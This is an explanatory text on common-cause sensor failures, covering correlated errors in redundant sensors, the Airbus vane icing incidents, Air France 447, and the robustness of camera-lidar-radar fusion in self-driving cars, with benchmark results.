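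The radars' silence was weak evidence of a false alarm at first. According to Forden and colleagues, the radars could give as much as 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. For about the first quarter of an hour, then, the radars would have shown nothing even if the missiles had been real. Their silence became strong evidence only after that. The main difficulty with two-system confirmation is that waiting for the radar uses up most of the extra time the satellites were built to provide. Petrov could judge the alarm sooner by asking whether five missiles made sense as an attack, but that depended on a guess about American strategy.

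The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit, over the eastern Atlantic, as a backup. The two satellites could view the American missile fields from very different angles, so at any moment at least one of them would be free of reflections. Both used infrared, so the backup did not add a second modality. The second angle worked against this fault because a mirror reflects sunlight in only one direction. A heat source that shines in all directions would still look the same to both satellites, and the officers would have to wait for the radar to rule that out.

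## Sensors that are wrong together

A heat source that shines in all directions could mislead both of the Soviet satellites at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several sensors fail for the same reason. The cause may be a condition around the sensors, such as ice, a shared mount, computer or calibration error, or an attacker who deceives several sensors at once. If the shared cause makes the readings match, comparing them does not reveal the error.

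### The effect of a small shared cause

In the earlier example, a lorry is in one of ten distance bands, and a camera and a radar each report the right band 90% of the time. We now add a 2% chance that something makes both report the same wrong band. In the other 98% of cases, the sensors behave as before.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.98 × 0.81 ≈ 0.794 |
| Both wrong, same band by chance | 0.98 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.001 |
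| Both wrong from the shared cause | 0.02 |

These are all the ways the sensors can agree, and their probabilities add up to 0.815. When the sensors agree, they are therefore right with probability 0.794/0.815, or about 0.974, down from 0.999 without the shared cause. They are wrong about one time in 39 instead of one in 730, and the shared cause accounts for about 95% of those errors.

If c is the probability of the shared cause, p the probability that a sensor is right when that cause is absent, and m the number of wrong answers, the general formula is

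P(right | agreement) = (1 − c)p² / [(1 − c)(p² + (1 − p)²/m) + c].

If the sensors never make errors of their own, p is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − c. With a 2% shared cause, agreement can therefore be at most 98% reliable, however good the sensors are. Cutting each sensor's own error rate from 10% to 1% raises the reliability of agreement only from 0.974 to 0.980. Halving the shared cause instead raises it to 0.986.

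A third sensor exposed to the same cause doesn't help either. If all three agree, the probability that they are right is 0.973, slightly less than with two. If ten such sensors agree, it is 0.945. The probability falls as sensors are added because ten sensors that are each right 90% of the time are seldom all right at once, whereas the shared cause in this example makes them all agree whenever it occurs.

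The 2% figure is invented but not extreme. It gives the two sensors an error correlation of about 0.15, while camera and lidar misses in Cao and colleagues' counts had a correlation of 0.40.

### When unanimity weakens the evidence

Gunn and colleagues studied this decline in general. Their model includes a rare, hidden failure state in which the measurements stop depending on the truth. Their main example is a police line-up, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from six people.

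They took the error rates from experiments with staged crimes. When the culprit was in the line-up, 52% of witnesses picked the right person. When the culprit was absent, 80% still picked someone, so an innocent suspect had about a 13% chance of being the one (80% divided by six). Gunn and colleagues then added a small probability c that the line-up is biased, for example because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt after n witnesses have all picked the suspect is

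[(1 − c)0.52ⁿ + c·0.9ⁿ] / [(1 − c)(0.52ⁿ + 0.13ⁿ) + 2c·0.9ⁿ].

| Unanimous witnesses | No biased line-ups | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 59% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 54% | 50% |

With a failure rate of 1%, unanimous witnesses cannot provide 95% certainty, however many there are. With a rate of one in 10,000, the probability that they are right peaks at five witnesses, and ten witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

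Human witnesses are so unreliable that when thirteen of them all pick the same suspect, their unanimity is good evidence of bias, even if bias is rare. In a fair line-up, thirteen witnesses will all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 5,000 times, but if the line-up is biased, they will all pick the suspect about one time in four. Gunn and colleagues point out that ancient Jewish law had a similar rule. The Sanhedrin, a court with 23 judges for ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom all the judges found guilty.

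The decline disappears if the failure rate is zero. It is temporary if the failed measurements still depend a little on the truth. In that case, confidence falls at first as failure becomes more likely, then rises towards certainty as the weak evidence accumulates. This can happen with a misaligned radar, which still gives useful evidence of distance, but not with a stuck needle, which gives no evidence.

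The decline hardly matters for good sensors. If each of ten sensors is right 99.9% of the time, they will nearly always be unanimous, so unanimity is not suspicious. If there is a 2% chance of a shared failure, their agreement is about 98% reliable whether there are two sensors or ten. The model also assumes that a failure affects every witness in the same way, but Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the police might run the procedure badly for some witnesses and properly for others.

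Engineers face the same problem when a computer repeats a test. Software that generates encryption keys checks whether a large number is prime by running a random test many times, and each pass is supposed to make an error much less likely. Gunn and colleagues calculate that rare hardware errors can cause the software to accept non-prime numbers up to 2⁸⁰ times as often as some standard analyses indicate.

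### Two frozen vanes off Perpignan

Airbus A320-family aircraft have three angle-of-attack vanes, one more than the Boeing 737 MAX. A third sensor should help identify which one is wrong, provided that only one is.

On 27 November 2008, an A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France on a check flight before its return from a German charter airline to its owner, Air New Zealand. The BEA, the French accident investigation authority, outlines the flight in *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*. While the aircraft was in level flight at about 32,000 feet, angle-of-attack vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving and stayed in the same position for the rest of the flight. About an hour into the flight, the crew lost control during a low-speed test, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. All seven people on board died.

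According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft with high-pressure water three days earlier, probably without properly taping over the gaps around the vanes. Water got into at least two of the three sensors. The vanes are heated but the inside of the sensor body isn't, so the water froze on the bearings in the cold air at altitude and blocked two of the vanes. One stuck at 4.2 degrees and the other at 3.7, both normal angles for cruising.

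The crew were testing an automatic protection that keeps the wing from reaching the angle at which it stalls. The captain slowed the aircraft and pulled the stick all the way back, expecting the protection to activate. It did not, because the computers were still receiving angles from cruise flight from the two frozen vanes. The third vane was moving freely and set off a stall warning when the speed had fallen to 99 knots, 62 seconds before the recordings end.

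Comparing the two frozen vanes would not have revealed the fault, because their readings differed by half a degree and even the redesigned 737 MAX software tolerates differences of almost 5.5 degrees. Taking the median of all three would also have failed, because the third vane's reading rose with the real angle while the median stayed at 4.2 degrees.

The frozen vanes were one of several causes. Airbus's manual allows the low-speed test only above about 10,000 feet, and the crew began it at little more than 4,000. The captain and co-pilot had no specific training for such flights, and the Air New Zealand pilot observing them had never performed one. After the stall warning, the horizontal tail remained at its full nose-up setting, and the captain neither reduced thrust nor reset the tail by hand. With more height and better preparation, the crew might have recovered, but they had no indication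 on board that the safety system they were testing could not work.

### The correct vane loses the vote

Six years later, frozen vanes triggered the same protection when there was no danger. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board took off from Bilbao in the rain. *Interim Report* (2015), from the German accident investigator BFU, describes the flight. The aircraft's three vanes had the same maker and part number. Eight minutes after take-off, in air at −35 °C, vanes 1 and 2 froze, and the angle the computers calculated from them stayed at 4.5 degrees for about an hour and a half.

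At first this had no effect. But the angle at which the protection acts gets smaller as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. When the A321 reached 67.5% of that speed near Pamplona, the angle had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading. The co-pilot then switched off the autopilot, and the protection immediately pushed the nose down. Although the co-pilot pulled the stick as much as three quarters of the way back, the nose dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 below. The aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute when the captain took over and stopped the descent with the stick fully back. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* puts the loss of height at about 4,000 feet.

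The flight-control computers calculated the mean of the three vanes' readings and rejected any vane whose reading differed from it by more than a set threshold. If two vanes are stuck at angle a and the third correctly reads b, the mean is (2a + b)/3. Each stuck reading differs from the mean by one third of the gap between a and b, and the correct reading differs by two thirds, so the correct vane always reaches the threshold first. The computers rejected it about a minute after the nose began to drop.

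The computers rejected the third vane because, as Aviation Safety Network explains, they took two similar values to be the correct ones when monitoring the vanes. This rejection didn't cause the dive. According to BFU, the computers used only vanes 1 and 2 for their calculations as long as both passed the check, so even before they rejected the third, it served only to help expose a single bad vane.

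The rejection misled the people looking for the fault. An onboard maintenance message named vane 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit that processed its data. The crew tried this, but it didn't help. The captain had to keep the stick more than halfway back to hold the aircraft level. Eventually the technicians looked at the values from all three vanes and suggested that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen. The crew switched off the unit for vane 2 some 55 minutes after the dive had begun. Since the computers had already rejected vane 3, they had only one vane left, and the flight-control system changed to a mode without this protection. The aircraft then flew normally and landed safely.

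In both incidents the wrong readings matched because the frozen vanes kept their last correct values, which were nearly the same because the vanes had been in the same steady airflow. This kind of fault also leaves little evidence. When the manufacturer examined the three A321 vanes with the BFU present, it found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain a blockage.

### What the regulators required

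Another warning came between Perpignan and the A321 incident. The European Aviation Safety Agency's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012) describes an A330, a larger Airbus, on which all the angle-of-attack sensors had recently blocked during a climb. No voting scheme can deal with that, because none of the sensors is still correct. The suspected cause was the cone-shaped plates on which the sensors were mounted. The agency had required plates of a similar design on the A320 family, and it now withdrew the requirement. A modification that airlines make to every sensor on an aircraft can become a shared cause of failure, even if it is meant to improve safety.

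EASA first required an emergency procedure, and in 2013 it ordered airlines to replace the conical plates with flat ones. After the A321 incident, it required another procedure, in which pilots switch off two of the three air-data units, as the Pamplona crew had in effect done. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) then ordered airlines to replace certain older sensors, including the make on the A321, because they appeared more vulnerable to bad weather than a newer Thales model. Airlines had 7 to 22 months to replace them, depending on the aircraft.

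The order to replace the make of sensor on the A321 covered the captain's and first officer's sensors. A later revision, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018), still allowed airlines to fit one version of the old sensor in the third, standby position. An aircraft can therefore have sensors from two makers, which is a modest form of diversity. But the two sensors that the computers had relied on at Pamplona are again the same model, in the same airflow. The new model is less likely to freeze, but failures of the two sensors are still not independent.

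Regulators also required better monitoring. A 2016 rule from the U.S. Department of Transportation ordered new flight-computer software to better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required a further upgrade after reports of multiple blockages. The FAA estimated that this upgrade would affect 1,250 aircraft in the United States and cost up to $8,225 each, which is cheap by aviation standards.

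### Air France 447

Ice can also disable several sensors without making them agree. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. It measured its airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. All three were the same model. According to the BEA's *Final Report* (2012), ice crystals probably obstructed the probes, and the measured airspeeds were inconsistent for a short time.

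The computers detected the inconsistency. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections. The two co-pilots then lost control of the flight path. They didn't connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The captain came back to the cockpit a minute and a half later, but none of the three recognised that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the airspeed readings went wrong, killing everyone on board.

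The probes were no more diverse than the vanes on the A321, and the shared cause was again ice, but the two devices fail differently. A blocked Pitot probe generally loses pressure, by an amount that depends on how much ice it contains and where. Three probes that ice up unevenly will therefore show different speeds, while two frozen vanes stay at nearly the same angle as each other. An engineer needs to know what value a failed sensor gives, as well as what makes it fail, to predict whether comparing sensors will reveal a common-cause failure.

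On the Air France flight, comparing the airspeed readings showed that they were unreliable, and the automation handed control to the crew, who had to fly by hand at high altitude at night. Most of the causes that BEA lists concern what the crew did and failed to recognise after that. Detecting the fault was not enough, because the system depended on the crew to respond well to the warning at once.

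### Shared causes in cars

A car's camera, lidar and radar differ far more from each other than three vanes do. Possenti and colleagues sort these sensors' faults by origin into five categories. The last, which they call synergistic, covers faults in which two different causes interact.

| Category | Example | Exposure of several sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Worn laser, dead pixels | Usually one sensor only |
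| Environmental | Fog, rain, dirt | Often several at once, to different degrees |
| Calibration | Shifted mount | Several, if they share the mount or a reference |
| Software | Repeated or late frames | Several, if they share a program or clock |
| Synergistic | Cracked lens with condensation | One or more, with confusing symptoms |

The catalogue of hardware faults is reassuring because each fault affects only one type of sensor, such as a cracked camera lens or a worn-out lidar laser. The environmental faults overlap much more. The catalogue lists rain, snow, airborne dust and dirt on the protective cover for cameras, lidar and radar, although the same weather usually degrades radar much less.

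Possenti and colleagues argue that sensor fusion methods, which combine data from several sensors into one estimate, often assume that the sensors degrade independently. They think this assumption is reasonable for an isolated environmental condition, such as low sun that blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distance, but that it can be wrong for calibration, software and synergistic faults.

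A calibration fault defeats redundancy partly because the sensors still work properly. Suppose a knock has turned the lidar slightly. Its point cloud is as sharp as before, so a check of the lidar alone finds nothing. Fusion software often gives a doubtful sensor less weight, but this doesn't correct the direction in which the lidar places a car. Comparing the lidar with other types of sensor can still detect the problem, as long as those sensors have stayed aligned.

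Comparing sensors with each other doesn't reveal a misalignment they share. If a camera, lidar and radar are mounted on one roof bracket and a car wash bends it sideways by one degree, all three will place a car 100 metres ahead 1.7 metres to one side of its true position, and the residuals between them will be zero. The same happens if a workshop aligns the camera and radar to a crooked lidar.

Shared timing can have a similar effect. If an overloaded computer delivers both camera and lidar data 0.4 seconds late with a fresh time stamp, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres a second receives two distances that are each 8 metres too long. The distances agree because both were correct 0.4 seconds earlier. Fusion software can't easily correct this kind of fault, because the data are already wrong when they arrive.

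Synergistic faults are difficult because their symptoms can look like an ordinary cluttered scene. A detector designed for single faults may miss them, and the fusion software may accept false objects as real. In one example from Possenti and colleagues, an unbalanced lidar scanner leaves gaps in the scan while fog scatters its pulses, producing a patchy point cloud with blind spots that come and go. In another, heat bends a radar's housing and changes the direction of its beam, which produces ghost targets that depend on the temperature.

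The evidence for this category is thin, however. Possenti and colleagues derived the combinations by pairing single faults from their other categories rather than collecting them from accidents. Their simulator also treats the three data streams separately, so testers have to schedule fog in both the camera and the lidar to simulate the same fog. The researchers did not calibrate the simulator's severity levels against damaged sensors. Testers can use it to learn that a fusion program is sensitive to a fault, but not how often the fault occurs on the road.

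### Agreement on an empty road

Common causes of failure are especially dangerous when they make sensors miss an object. Two sensors that miss the same lorry agree automatically, even if their readings haven't frozen or shifted in the same way.

Fog can make a camera and a lidar fail together because it reduces contrast in the camera picture and weakens lidar echoes. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a stopped car 80 metres ahead, and neither sensor gives false alarms. In clear air, each misses such a car 1% of the time, independently. If both report an empty road, the chance that the car is there falls from 1% to about one in a million. In thick fog, say each misses the car 90% of the time. Even if their failures within the fog are independent, both will miss it 81% of the time, and two reports of an empty road lower the chance only from 1% to 0.8%. Their agreement is then very weak evidence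 that the road is empty, although the reports look the same as they do in clear air.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect a lidar in fog to detect objects that aren't there, which will be true of some lidars in some fog. The lidar would then disagree with the camera, and the disagreement would warn of a problem. But carmakers have good reason to filter out echoes from droplets, and a strict filter also removes this warning. Possenti and colleagues list filters that discard valid detections as a software fault.

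A better design distinguishes between detecting no object and being unable to detect one. If a lidar receives echoes from the road surface, a kerb and a sign 90 metres away, but none from a car at 80 metres, that is evidence that no car is there. If it receives no echoes beyond 40 metres, the software should treat the road beyond that point as unknown, and the car should slow down. Wet asphalt can also absorb the pulses on a clear day, but then the only consequence is that the car slows down unnecessarily.

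### Reducing the shared causes

The most effective remedy is a sensor that the shared cause doesn't affect. In the example with ten distance bands, adding a third sensor exposed to the same 2% cause left the reliability of a unanimous answer at 0.973. If the third sensor is just as inaccurate but immune to that cause, a unanimous answer is correct with a probability of about 0.9997. The immune sensor usually disagrees when the other two are wrong together. A majority vote would then discard its correct reading, as the A321's computers did, so the system has to treat the disagreement as a warning instead of accepting the majority reading.

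The surest way to keep sensors from being wrong together is to use ones that work on different physical principles, though they can still fail together if they share a mount, power supply or clock. Mounting them separately protects against mud and knocks. Using different suppliers protects against a bad batch or a design flaw, unless the suppliers buy the same component from the same factory. Separately written software also helps, although Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate teams make some of the same mistakes.

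Diversifying sensors makes their readings harder to compare. Two identical vanes in the same airflow should match closely, so even a small difference suggests a fault. A camera and a radar differ by several metres even when both work, so the monitor needs a wider threshold. Diversity therefore reduces sensitivity to small faults in one sensor but protects against large faults that sensors share. This is probably a good trade for most safety systems, because an undetected small error is usually less dangerous than an undetected large one.

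Another check is whether a reading varies the way a real measurement would. Air is never perfectly still, and a working vane moves a little all the time, so two vanes that stay at exactly the same angle for many minutes are suspicious. After the A321 incident, BFU received analyses from several sources that had searched recordings of past flights to find out how often sensors had given inappropriate constant values. Similarly, a car's camera picture is suspicious if it doesn't change while the wheels are turning.

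The laws of motion provide a stronger check than agreement between vanes. The angle of attack is roughly the angle between where the nose points and where the aircraft is going. When the A321 was descending at 4,000 feet a minute, or 20 metres a second, it was flying at around 210 metres a second, so its path sloped down by about 5.5 degrees. Its nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon, so the wing was meeting the air at about 2 degrees, less than half the 4.5 degrees that the two frozen vanes indicated. Gyroscopes, an altimeter and an airspeed reading could therefore have shown that those two vanes were wrong, even though they outnumbered the third.

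Even this calculation could fail for the same reason as the vanes, because its airspeed comes from Pitot probes, which can ice up in the same cloud. Satellite measurements of speed and height would avoid the ice, but they give the aircraft's motion relative to the ground, so the result would be wrong in a strong wind.

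## What one bad input does to a system that combines its sensors

When one sensor is wrong and the others are right, the system still has enough good information to work with, but its performance depends on how it combines the readings. With graceful degradation, performance falls in proportion to the information lost, and the system detects the loss. For example, a car with a muddy camera would detect pedestrians about as well as a car with only radar and lidar, and it would adapt its driving. With brittle collapse, one bad input ruins the result even though the other inputs are still good.

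Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, propose that a system combining two sensors should do clearly better than either sensor alone when both work, and no worse than the remaining sensor when one fails. Many systems meet the first requirement but not the second.

### Fixed weights

The standard method of weighting each reading by the inverse of its error variance can fail badly. The camera and radar from the residual test have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 metres. Their inverse variances are 0.25 and 4, so the radar gets 94% of the weight and the camera 6%. When both work, the combined distance has a standard deviation of 0.49 metres, slightly better than the radar alone.

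| Fault | Error this adds to the combined distance | Typical error of the other sensor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Radar reads 20 m too far | 18.8 m | 2 m |
| Camera reads 20 m too far | 1.2 m | 0.5 m |

In both cases the car would do better to ignore the faulty sensor. It would also get no warning, because the formula calculates the combined standard deviation from the two variances and doesn't use the readings. The result still has a calculated standard deviation of 0.49 metres when it is almost 19 metres off.

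Adding a better sensor doesn't solve this. With a lidar whose standard deviation is 0.1 metres, the same radar fault shifts the result by only 0.8 metres. But the lidar now has 96% of the weight, so a 20-metre lidar fault shifts it by 19.2 metres. As with satellites, every added sensor also makes it more likely that at least one is faulty.

When sensors report plain distances, the system can avoid this problem by checking the readings with a residual test or a vote before combining them. The camera and the faulty radar differ by almost ten times the normal spread, so a residual test would flag them at once. Checking is harder in a neural network, which may combine the sensor data long before it calculates any distance.

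### Where the data come together

A trained system can combine its sensors at three stages: the raw data, the internal features of a neural network, or the finished detections.

Some systems combine camera and lidar data early in processing. They project each lidar point into the camera image and attach the colours or image features they find there. If mud covers a pedestrian in the image, the lidar points from that pedestrian are given the mud's colours or features. If the lidar fails, there are no points to attach anything to, so the camera's information is lost too.

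Other systems first turn each sensor's data into features, which are lists of numbers describing each part of the surroundings. Many designs place the features from all sensors on one bird's-eye-view map, which later layers process. Bad features from one sensor can then affect everything those layers calculate. Features also have no physical units, so an engineer can't simply subtract the lidar's features from the camera's and test the difference.

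In a third design, each sensor has its own program that produces a list of objects, and the system merges the lists. A fault in one sensor affects only that sensor's list, and the lists are easy to compare, but weak evidence gets lost. A pedestrian who is a faint shape in the picture and returns only a few laser pulses may fall below the threshold of both programs, although the two clues together would have been enough. Yu and colleagues add that the merging step is hard to include in the training, and that separate programs can cost more to run and maintain.

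Merging each sensor's finished list of detections handles missed objects better than false ones. *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes a tracker that keeps following objects by radar when the camera detects nothing, and by camera when the radar fails. It missed about 0.3% of objects. But in one frame the radar detected an object that wasn't there, and the combined output included a person who didn't exist. The tracker's false positive rate was above 4%, which the paper attributes to imperfect matching of radar and camera detections.

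Carmakers are nevertheless moving towards combining sensor data earlier, according to David Doria, an engineer at the car supplier Magna, in Mobility Engineering Tech (2026). Computers are now fast enough to do this, and it extracts more information from the same sensors. Doria acknowledges that early combination is harder to validate and explain.

### Why a network comes to depend on one sensor

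Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, explain the problem with a small linear model. The quantity to predict, y, depends on something only the first sensor measures (z₁), something only the second measures (z₂), and something both measure (z₃):

y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃.

Since both sensors measure z₃, the model can divide its weight between the two copies in any way, as long as g₁ + g₂ = β₃. Every division predicts y perfectly on clean data, so clean data give no reason to prefer a balanced one. Suppose β₁ and β₂ are 1, β₃ is 10, g₁ is 1, and g₂ is 9. A fault that adds 1 to everything the first sensor measures then shifts the prediction by 2, while the same fault in the second sensor shifts it by 10.

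An even division isn't always the safest. Let β₁ = 1, β₂ = 3 and β₃ = 4, and let random noise with a variance of 1 affect one sensor at a time. The mean squared error is then β₁² + g₁² or β₂² + g₂², depending on which sensor is noisy. An even division (g₁ = g₂ = 2) gives errors of 5 and 13, while g₁ = 3 and g₂ = 1 gives 10 for both. Taking more of the shared information from the sensor that otherwise matters less therefore improves the worst case, but only from 13 to 10, because fixed weights can distribute the damage between the sensors but can't prevent it.

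The model shows that training on clean data can produce a lopsided system, though ordinary least squares would usually produce the even division. Another probable cause of lopsidedness in real detectors is that one sensor makes the task much easier. A lidar measures positions directly, and once the network can place most objects with it, further training on clean data does little to improve the network's use of the camera. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that adding a camera to a lidar brought only a marginal gain.

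A system can depend most on a sensor that isn't its best at measuring distance. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* found that the camera-radar detectors it tested depended strongly on the camera. Interference with the radar usually did less damage, because radar data are sparse and the software often filters them before combining them with the camera image.

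Kim and Ghosh also tested a real detector, AVOD, which finds cars from a camera and a lidar. They added random noise to one sensor at a time and recorded the lower of the two scores. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding objects without raising false alarms. These are the results for cars of moderate difficulty:

| Training data | Score on clean data | Score with noise in one sensor, worse case |
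|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 72.7 | 41.8 |
| Some with noise in both sensors at once | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| Some with noise in one sensor at a time | 67.1 | 62.1 |

Training with noise in one sensor at a time works better, presumably because the network then trains on the situation that matters, with one good input and one bad one. Kim and Ghosh describe the drop in performance on clean data as minor, but in this table it is more than five points. They also trained and tested with the same kind of noise, whereas the noise a car meets on the road may differ from the noise used in training.

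### Benchmarks with damaged data

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) applied 27 kinds of artificial damage, each at five degrees of severity, to three public collections of road recordings and tested 24 detectors. The kinds of damage include weather, sensor noise, motion, distorted objects, and misalignment between the sensors.

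Their overall finding favours combining sensors. On the nuScenes recordings, a camera-lidar detector called BEVFusion fell from 68.5 to 61.0 on average, while CenterPoint, which uses only lidar, fell from 59.3 to 49.8, and BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, fell from 41.7 to 22.8. (These scores are mean average precision, or mAP, which averages over ten types of object and several tolerances for position.) The three averages aren't strictly comparable, because each covers only damage to the sensors that the detector uses. They also hide some collapses:

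| Damage | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | TransFusion (both) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 62.8 |
| Random noise in the pictures | 15.0 | 59.3 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| Lidar loses part of its field of view | 41.7 | 20.8 | 24.6 | 27.2 |
| Wrong correction of the lidar for the car's own motion | 41.7 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 27.6 |

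Where the damage affects only a sensor that a detector doesn't use, the table repeats the detector's clean score. In the last two rows, all the cameras work perfectly. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, scores 41.7, while the two detectors that combine the same images with data from a damaged lidar score between 9 and 28, which is brittle collapse. The comparison is rough because BEVFormer isn't simply the camera half of the other two, but the gap is large.

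Combining sensors can also make detection worse when the weather affects both. On a different collection, KITTI, the better of two detectors that combine sensors scored 85.9 for cars in clean data, and the best lidar-only detector scored 84.4. In simulated fog, the combined detector fell to 44.6 and the lidar-only one to 79.5. This reversal did not appear on nuScenes in snow, rain or fog. Dong and colleagues think this is because the nuScenes training data already include bad weather.

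Yu and colleagues studied mud in particular. They sprayed mud onto a transparent film, held the film over a camera lens, and photographed a white background. They then cut the spots out of these photographs and pasted them onto the nuScenes pictures, varying their size and position. They also tested the complete loss of the lidar:

| Detector | Clean | Mud on the cameras | Lidar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
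| DETR3D (cameras) | 34.9 | 14.3 | 34.9 |
| PointAugmenting (both) | 46.9 | 40.7 | 0 |
| MVX-Net (both) | 61.0 | 45.5 | 0 |
| TransFusion (both) | 66.9 | 65.5 | 0 |

Mud on the cameras cut the camera-only detector's score by more than half. TransFusion, which combines cameras with lidar, lost only 1.4 points, probably mainly because it made so little use of the cameras. When it had clean cameras but no lidar, it detected nothing at all. A small loss from a dirty camera is therefore a good sign only if the system can also cope without the other sensor.

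A subtler test gave a similar result. On a wet day, a black car can return so few laser pulses that it almost disappears from the lidar scan, while a white car beside it looks normal. Yu and colleagues imitated this by giving each object a 50% chance of losing its lidar points. TransFusion's score fell from 66.9 to 34.6, although the camera images still showed all of those objects.

### Snow and rain on real lenses

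Pasted mud is easy to control, but it is still artificial. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used recordings from a car whose camera really did get covered by the weather. They sorted 58 recordings by the state of the picture: 21 were clear, 28 partly covered, and 9 so badly obscured by snow, rain or fog that no objects were visible. They then took two detectors that use lidar and radar, L4DR and 3D-LRF, and added a camera to each. The scores are average precision for cars, seen from above:

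| Detector and state of the picture | Lidar and radar | Camera added | Camera added, weighted by picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, clear | 77.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| L4DR, partly covered | 78.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| L4DR, fully covered | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, clear | 68.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| 3D-LRF, partly covered | 73.0 | 65.5 | 74.5 |
| 3D-LRF, fully covered | 38.8 | 30.8 | 38.4 |

Adding the camera improved both detectors when the picture was clear and made both worse when it was fully covered. It also made 3D-LRF considerably worse when the picture was only partly covered. The researchers left the lidar and radar part of each detector unchanged during the camera's training, so the harm came from adding the camera's information rather than from worse processing of lidar and radar.

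The loss is similar in another task, labelling every point of a three-dimensional scene. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that sensor failures and misalignment can lower the scores of leading camera-lidar systems on this task by 5 to 16 points.

### Training with missing sensors

The simplest remedy is to remove a sensor's data at random during training, so that the network has to learn to manage without it. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, did this with BEVFusion by training it on each example three times, once with both sensors, once with lidar only, and once with cameras only. They also changed how the network combines the sensors, so that it averages the two sets of features when both are present and passes on a single set unchanged when one is missing.

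| Available sensors | BEVFusion | After the changes | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.9 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| Lidar only | 56.4 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| Cameras only | 1.1 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

The network did no worse than before when both sensors worked, and much better without cameras. With cameras only, its score rose from almost zero to 20.0, but the camera-only DETR3D scores 34.9 on the same recordings, so the network still fails the second half of Yu and colleagues' test. UniBEV, a detector designed for missing sensors, does about as well as DETR3D with cameras only but is weaker when both sensors work.

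Training with missing data helps less when data are present but wrong. Essl and colleagues also tested five kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and misalignment. On average, BEVFusion kept 74.9% of its score on clean data before the changes and 76.8% after them. This score is broader and includes errors in size, direction and speed. The gain was small probably because a misaligned sensor is harder to recognise than a missing one.

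*MambaFusion* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a detector trained with a 15% probability of sensor dropout. The detector kept 85% of its mAP without cameras and 67% without lidar, so the lidar still mattered more. These percentages don't show whether a single-sensor detector would have done better.

Sensors can also drop out for a moment. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, removed camera and lidar data independently. When each sensor was missing 30% of the time, both were missing 9% of the time, and the score of a detector called CMT fell from 70.1 to 42.9. The researchers then added a module that predicts the missing features from six earlier moments and gives less weight to predictions it estimates to be uncertain, which raised the score to 58.8. The module helped another detector, BEVFusion, less, raising its score from 43.3 to 50.6.

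Memory is a sensible way to bridge a short gap, since most of the road looks much the same a moment later. But if a child steps out from behind a van after the last good picture, the memory won't include the child. During a longer gap, the module also has to base new predictions on its own earlier ones. A car should therefore treat remembered objects as less certain than observed ones, and remembered empty road as the least certain.

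### Weights that depend on the quality of the picture

Mud or snow usually covers only part of a lens, so it is wasteful to switch off the whole camera. Park, Jeong and Yoon instead trained a small network to estimate the reliability of each part of the picture. The difficulty was that nobody had marked which parts of the pictures were covered. They solved it in four steps:

1. They used pictures that were either completely clear or completely covered, which are easy to label as a whole.
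2. They projected objects and surfaces from the lidar and radar data into these pictures, and trained the software to give a high similarity score where the camera features matched in a clear picture, and a low one in a covered picture.
3. They applied this comparison to partly covered pictures too. Places with a good match received a high reliability label, and places with a poor match a low one.
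4. They trained the small network to predict these labels from the picture alone.

The network therefore learns to recognise covered patches from the lidar and radar data, and after training it can do so without that data. It gives each patch a reliability R between 0 and 1, and the detector multiplies the camera features there by 0.2 + 0.8R. Features in a clear patch (R = 1) keep their full strength, while those in a covered patch (R = 0) are reduced to a fifth.

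The last column of the table for snow and rain shows the effect. With a fully covered lens, L4DR scored exactly the same as with lidar and radar alone, and 3D-LRF scored only 0.4 points lower. With a partly covered lens, both detectors did better than without the camera, because they could still use the clear parts.

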